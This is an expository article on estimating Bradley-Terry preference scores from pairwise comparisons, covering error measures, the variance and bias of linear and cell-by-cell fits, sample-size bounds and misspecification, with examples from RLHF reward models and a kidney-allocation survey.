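# Estimating preference scores from pairwise comparisons: the risk of linear and nonparametric estimators

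## Scores, comparisons and the meaning of risk

In a paired comparison, a person chooses which of two options they prefer. A statistician can use many such choices to estimate a score function, which gives each option a number, with higher numbers for more preferred options. Ernst Zermelo worked out how to do this for tournament players in 1929. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same model in 1952, and it is now called the Bradley-Terry model.

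Preference scores can be estimated from comparisons, or people can be asked for numbers directly. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tried both on an online labour market, with seven tasks such as judging the areas of circles or the distances between cities. Some subjects gave numbers and others only said which of two items was larger. When the numbers were converted into comparisons, they were wrong more often than the direct comparisons: 46% against 17% for the distances, and 18% against 6% for the circles. Comparing was also faster in all seven tasks. But each comparison yields only one bit, so a good set of scores takes many answers.

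Developers of language models collect such answers to build reward models. People choose between two responses to the same prompt. The developers fit a scoring function to these choices and then train the language model to write responses with high scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Market researchers run conjoint surveys, in which respondents choose between products described by their attributes, and use the scores to estimate what each attribute adds. *The Bradley-Terry Stochastic Block Model* (2025) cites a study that used this approach to estimate what the mode of transport contributes to a trip package.

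Researchers also use comparisons to find out what the public thinks should count in a hard allocation decision. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked 289 people which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age (30 or 70), drinking before diagnosis (one drink a month or five a day) and other health problems (none, or skin cancer in remission). Each respondent judged all 28 pairs of the eight possible patient profiles, which gave 8,092 answers.

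### The Bradley-Terry model

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a respondent prefers option A to option B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The log-odds of preferring A to B equal s(A) − s(B). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 4 gives 98%. Many authors write the model with strengths p = e^s instead of scores, and the probability becomes p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)).

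Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the formula by assuming that choices vary because each respondent adds a personal deviation to each option's common score and picks the option with the higher total. If the deviations follow a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped but skewed, the result is the Bradley-Terry formula. Normally distributed deviations give the older Thurstone model, which behaves much the same.

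On this reading, a score difference measures how lopsided a population's answers are, not how much better one option is. In the survey by Freedman and colleagues, the top profile has more than four times the strength of the runner-up because few respondents would pass over the top patient. As they point out, this does not mean that saving that patient is four times as important. The scores also describe the respondents as a group rather than any one of them. The follow-up paper, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), describes how everyone's answers went into a single set.

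Freedman and colleagues illustrate the fitting with three imaginary patients, a, b and c, and 100 answers on each pair. Respondents choose a over b 63 times, a over c 72 times, and b over c 58 times. The fitted strengths are 1.00, 0.57 and 0.40, so the scores, which are their logarithms, are 0, −0.56 and −0.92. With these scores, the formula gives probabilities of 64%, 71% and 59%. The match is close but cannot be exact, because the model requires the log-odds for a over c to equal the log-odds for a over b plus those for b over c. In the raw answers, the log-odds for a over c are 0.94 and the sum is 0.85. Sampling noise easily accounts for a gap this small. Larger gaps that persist as more answers are collected can mean that no score function fits the preferences.

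Adding 5 to all three scores leaves every difference, and therefore every probability, unchanged, so the two sets of scores can't be distinguished however many answers are collected. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, meaning that comparisons determine scores only up to an added constant. They fix the constant by convention, either setting one option's score to zero or making all the scores sum to zero. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that the convention is enough only if the comparisons connect all the options. If nobody compares options from one group with options from another, each group's scores can be shifted separately, and the answers don't determine the gap between the groups.

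The usual way to fit the model is maximum likelihood. For n answers, the log-likelihood of a score function s is

ℓ(s) = Σ log σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected)),

with one term for each answer, and the estimate is the s that makes ℓ(s) largest. When each option has its own score, the estimate has a simple property: every option's expected number of wins equals its actual number. In the example patient a won 63 + 72 = 135 times, and the fitted probabilities also predict 135. Reward models use the same criterion. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives their standard training loss as −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r is the score that the network assigns to a response.

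Maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate if some option wins every comparison, because raising that option's score always raises the likelihood. The estimate is finite and unique only if every split of the options into two groups leaves each group with at least one win over the other. Wang, Shah and Ravi (2019) point out in *Stretching the Effectiveness of MLE from Accuracy to Bias for Pairwise Comparisons* that the unrestricted estimator has infinite mean squared error, since there is always some chance that one option wins every comparison. Statements about its average error therefore need a bound on the scores or a penalty on large ones.

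### Features, cells and two kinds of fit

So far each option has had its own score. But options usually come with descriptions, and with these, one answer can help estimate the scores of many options. A feature is one number in the description, for instance 1 for a patient aged 70 and 0 for a patient aged 30. A feature cell is the set of all options that share one combination of feature values. The kidney survey has three two-valued features, so it has eight cells, one for each profile. If a feature is continuous, like income or text length, one can divide its range into bins and treat each combination of bins as a cell.

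A linear fit restricts the score function to weighted sums of p features:

s(x) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ.

The log-odds of preferring A to B are then the same weighted sum of the feature differences, so the problem becomes an ordinary logistic regression. Sun and colleagues trace this version to Springall's 1973 work. If a feature never differs between the two options in a comparison, it drops out of the model and its weight is not identifiable. When both options are responses to the same prompt, every feature that depends only on the prompt drops out in this way.

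A cell-by-cell fit gives each of the K cells its own free score, with no relation between one cell's score and another's. It has K − 1 free numbers, because of the arbitrary constant. In the kidney survey that means seven, against three for the linear fit. Freedman and colleagues computed both. Here are their results as scores, with the most preferred profile at zero:

| Patient | Cell-by-cell fit | Linear fit |
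|---|---|---|
| 30, rare drinking, healthy | 0 | 0 |
| 30, rare drinking, cancer | −1.44 | −1.23 |
| 30, frequent drinking, healthy | −2.27 | −2.03 |
| 70, rare drinking, healthy | −2.66 | −2.42 |
| 30, frequent drinking, cancer | −3.33 | −3.26 |
| 70, rare drinking, cancer | −3.73 | −3.65 |
| 70, frequent drinking, healthy | −4.48 | −4.45 |
| 70, frequent drinking, cancer | −5.89 | −5.68 |

(The published table has the linear fit's values in the wrong rows. In a linear fit the strengths must multiply across attributes, and they do so only if the values run in order of profile number, as they do here.)

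The linear fit subtracts 2.42 points for age, 2.03 for drinking and 1.23 for cancer, whatever the patient's other attributes are. In the cell-by-cell fit, these penalties can vary with the other attributes, so cancer lowers a young light drinker's score by 1.44 points but a young heavy drinker's by only 1.06. The two fits still rank the eight patients identically.

With eight cells and 8,092 answers, either approach is feasible. Ten two-valued features would make 1,024 cells, and twenty would make more than a million, while the linear fit would go from 10 weights to 20. In reward modelling, Sun and colleagues note, a typical dataset contains each response in just one comparison. There are then half as many answers as responses, so a separate score for each response is not feasible. They contrast this with public rankings of chatbots, where 130 models shared more than 1.7 million comparisons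 and individual scores work well. A reward model has to compute its scores from features instead. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the simplest design as a linear score on a language model's internal representation of the prompt and response. For LLaMA 7B, a small model by present standards, p is then 4,096.

### Four measures of error

Which fit is better depends on what counts as an error. Write s for the true score function and ŝ for the estimate.

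The **squared error of score differences** is the squared gap between the estimated difference ŝ(A) − ŝ(B) and the true difference s(A) − s(B), averaged over pairs A and B. Using differences avoids the arbitrary constant in the scores. This measure matters when somebody will use the scores as quantities, for example to work out how large a discount would make up for a slower train.

The average depends on which pairs it includes and how often. Shah and colleagues analyse two versions, one that treats all options alike and one that weights pairs by how often respondents compared them. An estimate can do well on the weighted version but badly on pairs that few respondents compared.

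**Excess log-loss.** If P is the true probability that respondents prefer A to B, and Q the estimated one, the excess log-loss on that pair is

P log(P/Q) + (1 − P) log((1 − P)/(1 − Q)).

Excess risk is the amount by which the estimate's average log-loss on new answers exceeds that of the true score function. It is the natural measure for predicting answers, such as the share of customers who will take one product over another, and maximum likelihood is meant to reduce it. For small errors, it is roughly ½P(1 − P) times the squared error of the score difference, where P is the true probability that the first item is preferred. The factor P(1 − P) is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair and about 0.018 when the scores are 4 apart, so the same error in the score difference adds about fourteen times as much risk for the even pair. An estimate that gives a possible answer a probability of zero has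 infinite log-loss, so Sun and colleagues cap the loss in their theory.

**Share of pairs ordered correctly.** This is the proportion of pairs for which ŝ and s agree on which option has the higher score. Work on reward models calls it accuracy, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it formally. Benchmarks usually take recorded judgements as the standard because nobody can observe the true scores. If each judgement is a single answer, even the true score function falls short of 100%. On pairs whose true scores differ by 1, it agrees with only 73% of the answers.

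Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs to be right only up to a monotonic transformation, because it is used to identify the better response. The kidney study by Freedman and colleagues supports this for its own use of the scores, which was to break ties between equally large sets of transplants. When they replaced the scores with evenly spaced weights from 1 down to 0.993 in the same order, the simulated exchange matched nearly the same patients. But Razin and colleagues prove that the right order is not enough when the scores are used to train a language model. If a reward model gives nearly equal scores to all the responses that the language model is likely to write, training barely changes the language model, even if every pair is in the right order. A less accurate reward model with more widely spread scores can then produce a better language model. Their experiments with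 models of up to 8 billion parameters agree with the theory.

Suppose someone picks the option with the highest estimated score from a menu. The **regret** is the true score of the best option on the menu minus the true score of the option picked. It is the right measure when the scores are used only to make a single choice. Errors about options too weak to be picked add no regret, and confusing two nearly equal favourites adds little. Regret depends on the menu as well as the estimate, because an error about the lowest-scoring options can cause large regret when the better ones are unavailable.

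These measures can disagree about which of two estimates is better. Suppose the true scores of A, B and C are 0.5, 0 and −4. A swapped estimate of 0, 0.5 and −4 reverses the order of A and B but gives C the correct score. A stretched estimate of 0.5, 0 and −6 gets A and B right but puts C much too low.

| Measure, over the three pairs | Swapped estimate | Stretched estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error of differences | 0.50 | 2.67 |
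| Mean excess log-loss | 0.042 | 0.011 |
| Pairs ordered correctly | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Regret with all three on the menu | 0.5 | 0 |

The swapped estimate is more than five times better by squared error but worse by every other measure. The stretched estimate is off by 2 points on both pairs that involve C, but respondents hardly ever choose C. It puts the probability that they prefer B to C at 99.8%, when the true probability is 98.2%. Someone forecasting answers would hardly notice this error, but it would badly mislead anyone using the scores to decide how much compensation would make C acceptable.

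### Variance and approximation bias

An estimator's risk is its error averaged over the samples of answers it might have received. Unless stated otherwise, the error is the mean squared error of score differences. One reason for this choice is that the risk then splits exactly into two parts with different causes.

Take one pair of options. Let δ be the true score difference and D the estimated one. D is random, because another round of answers would have produced another estimate. Let m be its average over all such rounds. Then

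D − δ = (D − m) + (m − δ).

Square both sides and take the expectation:

E[(D − δ)²] = E[(D − m)²] + (m − δ)² + 2(m − δ) E[D − m].

The last term is zero because m is the average of D, which leaves the variance of D plus the square of its bias. Averaging over pairs gives the same split for the whole risk. The argument does not depend on the Bradley-Terry model or on how D was obtained. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) states the general version for a vector of parameters and notes that it holds for any estimator under very mild conditions. Predicting individual answers would add a third term for the randomness of the answers, which no estimator can remove.

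The bias has two sources. Let δ* be the difference that the fit would converge to with unlimited data. Then m − δ is m − δ*, the bias from having a finite sample, plus δ* − δ, the gap that remains because the true score function lies outside the fitted class. The average of (δ* − δ)² is the approximation bias. Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, warn against treating bias and approximation error as the same thing. The two coincide in ordinary least squares, but not in general.

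For the Bradley-Terry model, the finite-sample bias is usually small, but a tight bound on the estimated scores can increase it. Wang and colleagues study d options with k comparisons of every pair, and an estimator that keeps all scores within a bound. If the bound equals the largest true score, estimates cannot go beyond that score, so the fit underrates the best options and overrates the worst. The resulting bias can be of order 1/√(dk), the same order as the random error in a single score. Loosening the bound by any fixed amount reduces the bias to about 1/(dk), up to logarithmic factors.

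With that precaution and a fixed number of parameters, the finite-sample bias shrinks like 1/n for n answers. Its square is then negligible beside the variance, which also shrinks like 1/n. Squaring the whole bias also produces a cross term of order 1/n times the gap δ* − δ. When that gap is around 1/√n, variance and approximation bias are of similar size, and the cross term is only of order 1/n^1.5. So when the choice between a simple and a rich fit is close, risk is approximately variance plus approximation bias.

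Brown and Ali show that log-loss has a similar split, with a different kind of average in place of m, but that the same form fails for the count of right and wrong classifications. It also fails for the share of pairs ordered correctly, which more variance can even increase. Suppose A is truly better than B, but a fit is biased and its estimated difference averages −0.2. With almost no variance, the fit orders the pair wrongly every time. If the estimate is normally distributed around −0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4, the fit orders the pair correctly 31% of the time.

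In the kidney survey, the cell-by-cell estimates of how much cancer lowers a patient's score range from 1.06 to 1.44 points across the four combinations of age and drinking, while the linear fit gives 1.23 for all four. If respondents weigh cancer differently depending on the patient's age and drinking, the linear fit is off by up to 0.2 points, and adding respondents would not correct it. Otherwise the spread is noise, and the cell-by-cell fit adds variance without reducing bias. This survey is too small to tell which is true with much confidence. In a survey a hundred times larger, random errors would be about a tenth as big, and any remaining spread would reflect differences in preferences.

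## The variance of a linear fit

If the true score function is a weighted sum of the p features, a linear fit has no approximation bias, and all of its risk comes from having a finite number of noisy answers. That risk depends on the number of answers, how lopsided they are and which pairs respondents compared.

### Logistic regression on feature differences

Let d be the vector of p feature differences between the first and the second option in a comparison, and β the vector of true weights. The linear fit is a logistic regression of the answers on d, with no intercept. Let y be 1 if the respondent chose the first option and 0 if not. The maximum-likelihood estimate β̂ solves

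Σ (y − P̂) d = 0,

where P̂ is the fitted probability and the sum runs over the n answers. For a two-valued feature like cancer, this means that the fit reproduces the number of times respondents chose the patient with cancer over the one without.

The information matrix J is the average of P(1 − P) ddᵀ over the comparison distribution, where P is the true probability that the respondent prefers the first option. Close to the true weights, the equation for β̂ is nearly linear, and solving it gives

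β̂ − β ≈ J⁻¹ · (1/n) Σ (y − P) d.

Each y has variance P(1 − P), so if the answers are independent, the average on the right has covariance J/n and β̂ has covariance J⁻¹/n.

For a pair with feature difference d, the mean squared error of the estimated score difference is dᵀJ⁻¹d / n. To average this over the comparison distribution, let C be the average of ddᵀ, often called the data covariance. The result is

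risk ≈ trace(J⁻¹C) / n.

When answers are close to even, P(1 − P) is about ¼ and J is about C/4. Then J⁻¹C is four times the p × p identity matrix, its trace is 4p, and the risk is about 4p/n.

This formula does not depend on the number of options. A typical error of 0.1 points corresponds to a risk of 0.01, and reaching that risk takes 400p comparisons. With 20 binary features, that is 8,000 comparisons, even though the features define more than a million cells. With the 4,096 internal features of LLaMA 7B, it is 1.6 million.

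### Lopsided answers

An answer that was almost certain in advance gives little information about the score difference. Raising the difference from 0 to 1 moves the probability P from 50% to 73%, a change that takes few answers to detect. Raising it from 4 to 5 only moves P from 98.2% to 99.3%. The information in one answer is the squared slope of the logistic curve divided by the variance of the answer. Both the slope and the variance equal P(1 − P), so the information is also P(1 − P).

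| Score difference | P | P(1 − P) | Answers needed to match one even answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 14 |

Li and Xu (2026) point out in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* that P(1 − P) lies between 1/(4eᵐ) and ¼, where m is the largest score difference among the compared pairs. The constant 4 in the risk can therefore rise to at most 4eᵐ.

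This upper limit is usually much too high, because it is calculated as if every comparison were as lopsided as the most lopsided one. In the kidney survey, the linear fit puts the best and worst patients 5.68 points apart, so the limit on the constant is 1,172. Computing J from the fitted weights and all 28 pairs gives a constant of about 12, so the risk is three times as large as it would be if the answers were evenly split. The constant is this low because some pairs set one drawback against another. For example, a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker are only 0.39 points apart, so comparing them gives about 70 times as much information as comparing the best and worst patients.

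With 8,092 answers, a risk of 12p/n means a typical error of about 0.07 points. The true error is probably larger, because each respondent gave 28 answers, and answers from the same person are not independent if people differ in their preferences.

Lopsidedness does not affect log-loss in the same way, because when a comparison gives little information about the scores, errors in the scores also barely change the forecast. Excess log-loss is about ½P(1 − P) times the squared error, which averages to ½ trace(J⁻¹J)/n, or p/(2n), whatever the true weights are.

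### Directions that few comparisons touch

The average risk can be small even when some errors are large. Suppose there are two features and 1,000 nearly even comparisons. In 990 of them the options differ by one unit on the first feature only, and in the other ten by one unit on the second only. The variance of the first weight is 4/990, or about 0.004, and that of the second is 4/10, or 0.4. The average over the comparisons is 4p/n = 0.008, because only 1% of them have the large error. But for a pair that differs by one unit on the second feature only, the expected squared error is 0.4, which is 50 times the average.

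A finite-sample bound by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, has the same limitation. Their estimator keeps the length of the weight vector below a fixed limit. If the comparisons touch every direction, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

(β̂ − β)ᵀ C (β̂ − β) ≤ K (p + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n).

Here C is computed from the collected comparisons, so the left side is the average squared error over those comparisons. K is an unspecified constant. γ is the value of P(1 − P) when the score difference equals the product of the maximum allowed lengths of the weight vector and the feature vectors. If the comparisons don't cover every direction, Zhu and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix to C, which need not change the rate.

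The bound confirms the rate p/n without a large-sample approximation, but it is a poor guide to how many answers to collect. If γ corresponds to a score difference of 4, 1/γ² is about 3,200, whereas the constant in the leading risk would be only 57 even if every comparison were that lopsided. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that many existing bounds for reward models cannot be computed, and derive an alternative from a linear approximation around the fitted parameters.

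Weighting by C scales each error by how much the comparisons vary in its direction. To bound the error in the weights themselves, one has to divide by the smallest eigenvalue of C, which is 0.01 in the two-feature example. If that eigenvalue is zero, the answers leave some combination of weights undetermined. This always happens when there are too few options for the number of weights. Comparisons among ten options span at most nine directions, so they can't identify more than nine weights, however often respondents repeat them.

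*On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons* (Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues, 2021) studied options with normally distributed features, compared in random pairs. When an option appears in several pairs, the feature differences of those pairs are dependent, which many earlier proofs had ignored. The paper showed that, ignoring logarithmic factors, about p/ε² options and p/ε² comparisons per option are sufficient to find the direction of the weight vector to within ε. This is many more comparisons than one would expect from 4p/n.

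Poor coverage is especially harmful when somebody picks the option with the highest estimated score. That rule favours options whose scores are too high, and the largest overestimates occur where comparisons are scarce. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with four options in which the expected regret of this rule is at least 0.1 for every sample size n above one. A more cautious rule first subtracts a margin from each estimated score, with a larger margin for options that the comparisons cover poorly. In the same case, its regret shrinks like 1/√n. The general guarantee for the cautious rule depends on how well the comparisons cover the best option.

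### When the estimate exists

All of this assumes that β̂ is close to β, but without a limit on the weights, β̂ may not be finite. This happens when the answers are separated, meaning that some weight vector contradicts none of them and gets at least one strictly right. Each doubling of those weights then raises the likelihood, and there is no maximum.

The unbeaten option in the previous section is the simplest case of separation. In a linear fit, an unbeaten option doesn't prevent a finite estimate as long as other comparisons push the same weights in the opposite direction. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) notes that when a model also gives every option its own score, no finite estimate exists if any option has no wins or no losses.

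In the two-feature example, only ten comparisons give information about the second weight. If each option is equally likely to win, all ten agree with probability 1 in 512. If the true score difference is 3, the better option wins all ten 62% of the time, and the estimated weight is then infinite. Strong preferences therefore make separation more likely, as do many features.

*The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) makes this precise for logistic regression with normally distributed features. When n and p are both large, the estimate almost always exists if p/n is below a threshold that depends on the size of the true weights, and almost never exists if p/n is above it. When the answers are coin flips, the threshold is p/n = 1/2, or two comparisons per feature (Cover, 1965). Methods that correct the estimate's bias when there are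 many features work only below the threshold, according to *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023).

Survey features are often two-valued, which makes the threshold less simple. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024) found in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* that with such features, the estimate's behaviour depends strongly on the direction of the true weights. If one feature carries nearly all the weight, every comparison in which it differs is about equally lopsided. But when many features share the weight, their effects often nearly cancel, which produces close comparisons that prevent separation.

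### How many comparisons the formula needs

Li and Xu ask how many answers it takes before the unrestricted estimate exists and J⁻¹/n describes its error. They allow any fixed list of comparisons, so their results apply to questionnaires whose designers chose the pairs. They split the error into

β̂ − β = random term + second-order bias + remainder.

The random term is the approximation to β̂ − β derived above, with J computed for the actual list of comparisons, and it accounts for the 4p/n.

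The second-order bias is deterministic and shrinks like 1/n. It arises because the logistic curve bends, and it pushes estimated score differences away from zero. With 50 answers on a single pair whose true score difference is 2, the bias is 0.07 and the random term has a standard deviation of 0.44.

With many features, small biases can add up. Li and Xu study the largest error on any compared pair. The random term contributes up to about √(μp/n), and the bias up to about μp^1.5/n. The factor μ measures how poorly the worst-covered pair on the list is covered relative to the average. It equals 1 if the list covers all pairs equally well, and 50 in the two-feature example. To guarantee that the bias is smaller than the random term, n must be of order p².

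Li and Xu compare the estimate with the minimax rate, which is the lowest worst-case risk that any estimator can achieve. These are the numbers of comparisons that suffice to reach it, leaving out constants, logarithms, μ and powers of eᵐ:

| Aim | Sufficient | p = 24 | p = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite estimate, minimax rate for log-loss | p^1.5 | 118 | 262,000 |
| Minimax rate for the weights | p^1.5 to p² | 118 to 576 | 262,000 to 16.8 million |
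| Minimax rate for the largest error on a compared pair | p² | 576 | 16.8 million |

For the weights, the sample size needed to reach the minimax rate is near p^1.5 if the comparisons determine all directions about equally well, and near p² if they determine one direction much worse than the rest. It stays bounded as the information about that direction approaches zero, whereas in some earlier theory it grew without limit. A poorly covered direction still makes the error itself large.

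The omitted factors are large. The condition for existence contains the cube of eᵐ, where m is the largest score difference, and this cube is about 8,100 when m = 3. Simulations by Li and Xu suggest that far fewer comparisons are enough in practice. With p = 50 features, the estimate usually did not exist with up to about 150 comparisons, but it almost always existed by the time there were 354 (p^1.5). Its error was close to the limit set by J⁻¹/n at 1,650 comparisons, well below p² = 2,500.

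Li and Xu ran another simulation based on a real survey, in which employees of the University of California, Davis chose between flights that differed in price, carbon emissions, departure airport and whether they were non-stop. Li and Xu let the weights vary with traits such as age and number of recent flights, which made 24 weights. They estimated the weights from the real answers, rescaled them so that the largest score difference was 3, and generated new answers. With 24 to 48 comparisons, the estimate almost never existed. With 192, it nearly always existed, but its error was still well above the theoretical limit. The error approached the limit only after about 250 comparisons. For flights to Washington, a minority of very bad samples accounted for much of the error above the limit. Both simulations used comparisons selected to be informative, so more would probably be needed if they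 were chosen haphazardly.

In both simulations, a small change to the method, the Firth correction, gave more stable results. It adds ½ log det J to the log-likelihood, where J is evaluated at the candidate weights. This term falls without limit as the weights grow, because extreme weights make every answer predictable, so the answers provide no information. The estimate is therefore always finite if the comparisons cover every direction. The correction also removes the leading part of the bias.

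For a single pair, the correction amounts to adding half a win to each side. Ten wins out of ten then give a score difference of log(10.5/0.5) = 3.0 instead of infinity. Adding a whole win to each side would give 2.4, and adding a tenth of a win would give 4.6. Li and Xu warn that when answers are separated, the size of the estimate mostly reflects the chosen penalty. They recommend the correction as a default for small surveys, but know of no finite-sample error bounds for it when there are many features.

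### When few features matter

If only k of the p weights are nonzero, the risk can be much lower, even if we don't know which ones. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, proved that the best achievable rate falls from p/n to k log(p/k)/n. If 40 of 4,096 weights are nonzero, k log(p/k) is 185, so the rate is 22 times lower.

Reaching this rate directly requires fitting every possible set of k features, which is not feasible. A practical alternative is to add an ℓ₁ penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the sum of the absolute weights from the log-likelihood and sets many weights to exactly zero. Yao and colleagues show that the error is then of order k log(p)/n, which is nearly the best possible, if the data covariance meets certain conditions. Without those conditions, they guarantee only an error of order √(k log(p)/n). Ignoring constants,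 this weaker guarantee improves on the ordinary fit's p/n only when n is below p²/(k log p), or about 50,000 comparisons in this example.

How much sparsity helps also depends on the features. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a phone buyer may care mainly about price, camera and interface. There is less reason to expect that only a few coordinates of a language model's internal representation matter. Still, Yao and colleagues report that estimators that exploit sparsity predicted preferences better than common baselines on language-model data.

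Sparsity in the scores helps only if the fitted model preserves it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without first fitting a reward model. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) analyses a task in which a model writes two tokens and the true reward for the first token depends on only k features. A reward model can use this sparsity, and its error is at most of order √(k log(p)/n). DPO has to learn how good each first token is given what may follow it. That quantity depends on the original language model's probabilities as well as the reward and is no longer sparse, so DPO's error is at least of order p/n. As before, these bounds favour the reward model only when n is below roughly p²/(k log p). In the paper's experiments with GPT-2 Large and 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, reward models did better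 than DPO when data were scarce.

### Predicting preferences and recovering weights

A linear fit can predict preferences well and still get the weights wrong. In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) find that noise in the answers affects predicting preferences and estimating weights in opposite ways.

Suppose respondents always choose the option with the higher score. Correctly predicting all but a share ε of their choices on new pairs then takes roughly p/ε comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the new pairs come from the same distribution as the old ones. But recovering the weights can still be impossible. If one patient in every pair is younger, drinks less and is healthier, respondents always choose that patient. Any weights that penalise age, drinking and poor health fit these answers perfectly, and more answers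 of the same kind don't narrow the weights down.

Bradley-Terry noise solves this problem, because the frequency of each answer reveals the size of the score difference. With the linear weights from the kidney survey, respondents choose the younger of two otherwise identical patients 92% of the time, and the one without cancer 77% of the time. The percentages show that age matters more than cancer, although the majority answer is predictable in both cases. Ge and colleagues extend the argument to other noise distributions. The weights can be recovered at the usual rate if the smallest eigenvalue of C stays above a fixed positive number and the assumed form of the noise is correct. An analyst who can choose the pairs can recover the weights even without noise.

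Noise makes it harder to learn to order pairs correctly. If two options differ by 0.01 points, respondents prefer the better one 50.25% of the time, and it takes about 150,000 answers to identify it with reasonable confidence. Ge and colleagues use nearly tied pairs like this to prove that no method can efficiently learn to order pairs correctly for every possible distribution of pairs. With suitably spread-out features, near-ties are rare enough for efficient learning. The impossibility result depends on counting every wrongly ordered pair equally, however close the scores, whereas getting a difference of 0.01 slightly wrong adds almost nothing to squared error or regret.

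## What a linear fit learns when preferences are not linear

A linear fit gives each feature one weight, whatever the values of the other features, but how much people value one feature often depends on another. For example, *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) notes that the best summary is more concise than the best piece of creative writing. Task type depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a comparison and cancels out. A linear fit on task type and conciseness therefore gives conciseness the same weight in both tasks, even if people want shorter summaries and longer stories.

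A linear model is linear in the features the analyst chooses. An analyst who suspects this interaction can add the product of task type and conciseness as a feature, which gives conciseness a separate weight for each task type. But nobody knows in advance which interactions matter, and even 20 attributes have 190 pairwise products.

### The limit of the fit

A model is misspecified when the true score function lies outside the class that the analyst fits. The maximum-likelihood weights still converge as answers accumulate, provided that the comparisons cover every direction. Their limit β* is the weight vector with the lowest expected log-loss over the comparison distribution, and it satisfies

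E[(P − P*) d] = 0.

Here P is the true probability that the respondent chooses the first option, and P* = σ(β*ᵀd) is the fitted probability in the limit. This is the equation for β̂ with an unlimited sample. The errors P − P* can be nonzero on every pair, as long as they cancel out for each feature.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that Bradley-Terry training projects the true preference probabilities onto the fitted class. The proof is short. If respondents prefer A to B with probability P and the model predicts Q, the expected log-loss on this pair is

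−P log Q − (1 − P) log(1 − Q).

This equals the log-loss of the true probability P, which is the same for every model, plus the excess log-loss of Q. Averaging over all pairs gives

expected log-loss = constant + average excess log-loss,

where each pair counts in proportion to how often respondents compare it. The fit therefore converges to the member of the class whose probabilities are closest to the true ones in this weighted sense. The theorem applies equally to linear functions, neural networks and cell-by-cell fits, and it holds even if no true score function exists.

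If the class contains the true score function, that function has zero excess log-loss on every pair, so the weighting of pairs doesn't affect the limit. Otherwise, a better fit on some pairs means a worse fit on others, and the weighting determines the compromise. More answers bring β̂ closer to β* but don't reduce the error that remains at β*. Two surveys of the same population can converge to different values of β* only because they ask about different pairs.

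### One weight for two opposite effects

Suppose options have two attributes, each coded +1 or −1, and the effect of the first attribute is 0.3 plus 0.5 times the second. The effect per unit is then 0.8 when the second attribute is +1 and −0.2 when it is −1. Respondents only compare options that differ in the first attribute and share the second. Moving the first attribute from −1 to +1 is a change of two units, so the true score difference is 1.6 when the shared attribute is +1 and −0.4 when it is −1. The share of respondents who choose the option with +1 on the first attribute is σ(1.6) = 83.2% in the first case and σ(−0.4) = 40.1% in the second.

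The second attribute never differs within a pair, so it drops out of the linear fit. That leaves a single weight w and a single fitted probability, σ(2w), for both groups. The equation for β* requires this probability to equal the overall share of respondents who choose +1. If 90% of the comparisons have the second attribute at +1, then

σ(2w) = 0.9 × 0.832 + 0.1 × 0.401 = 0.789.

The log-odds of 0.789 are 1.32, so w is 0.66. In the rare group, the fit predicts that 79% of respondents choose +1, but 60% choose −1.

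With an even split, the overall share is 61.7%, its log-odds are 0.48, and w is 0.24. The same people with the same preferences can produce any weight between −0.2 and 0.8:

| Comparisons with the second attribute at +1 | Overall share choosing +1 | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83.2% | 0.80 |
| 90% | 78.9% | 0.66 |
| 50% | 61.7% | 0.24 |
| 10% | 44.4% | −0.11 |
| 0% | 40.1% | −0.20 |

The weight changes sign when the first group makes up about 23% of the comparisons. On either side of that point, the fit gets the order wrong in one of the two groups.

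In both cases, the fitted weight is lower than the average effect, which is 0.70 with the 90:10 split and 0.30 with the even split. It is lower because the fit averages probabilities, and the logistic curve is flatter at a difference of 1.6 than at −0.4. For small errors, the projection is roughly a least-squares fit to the true score differences, with each pair weighted by P(1 − P) times its frequency. Lopsided pairs therefore influence the fit less than close ones.

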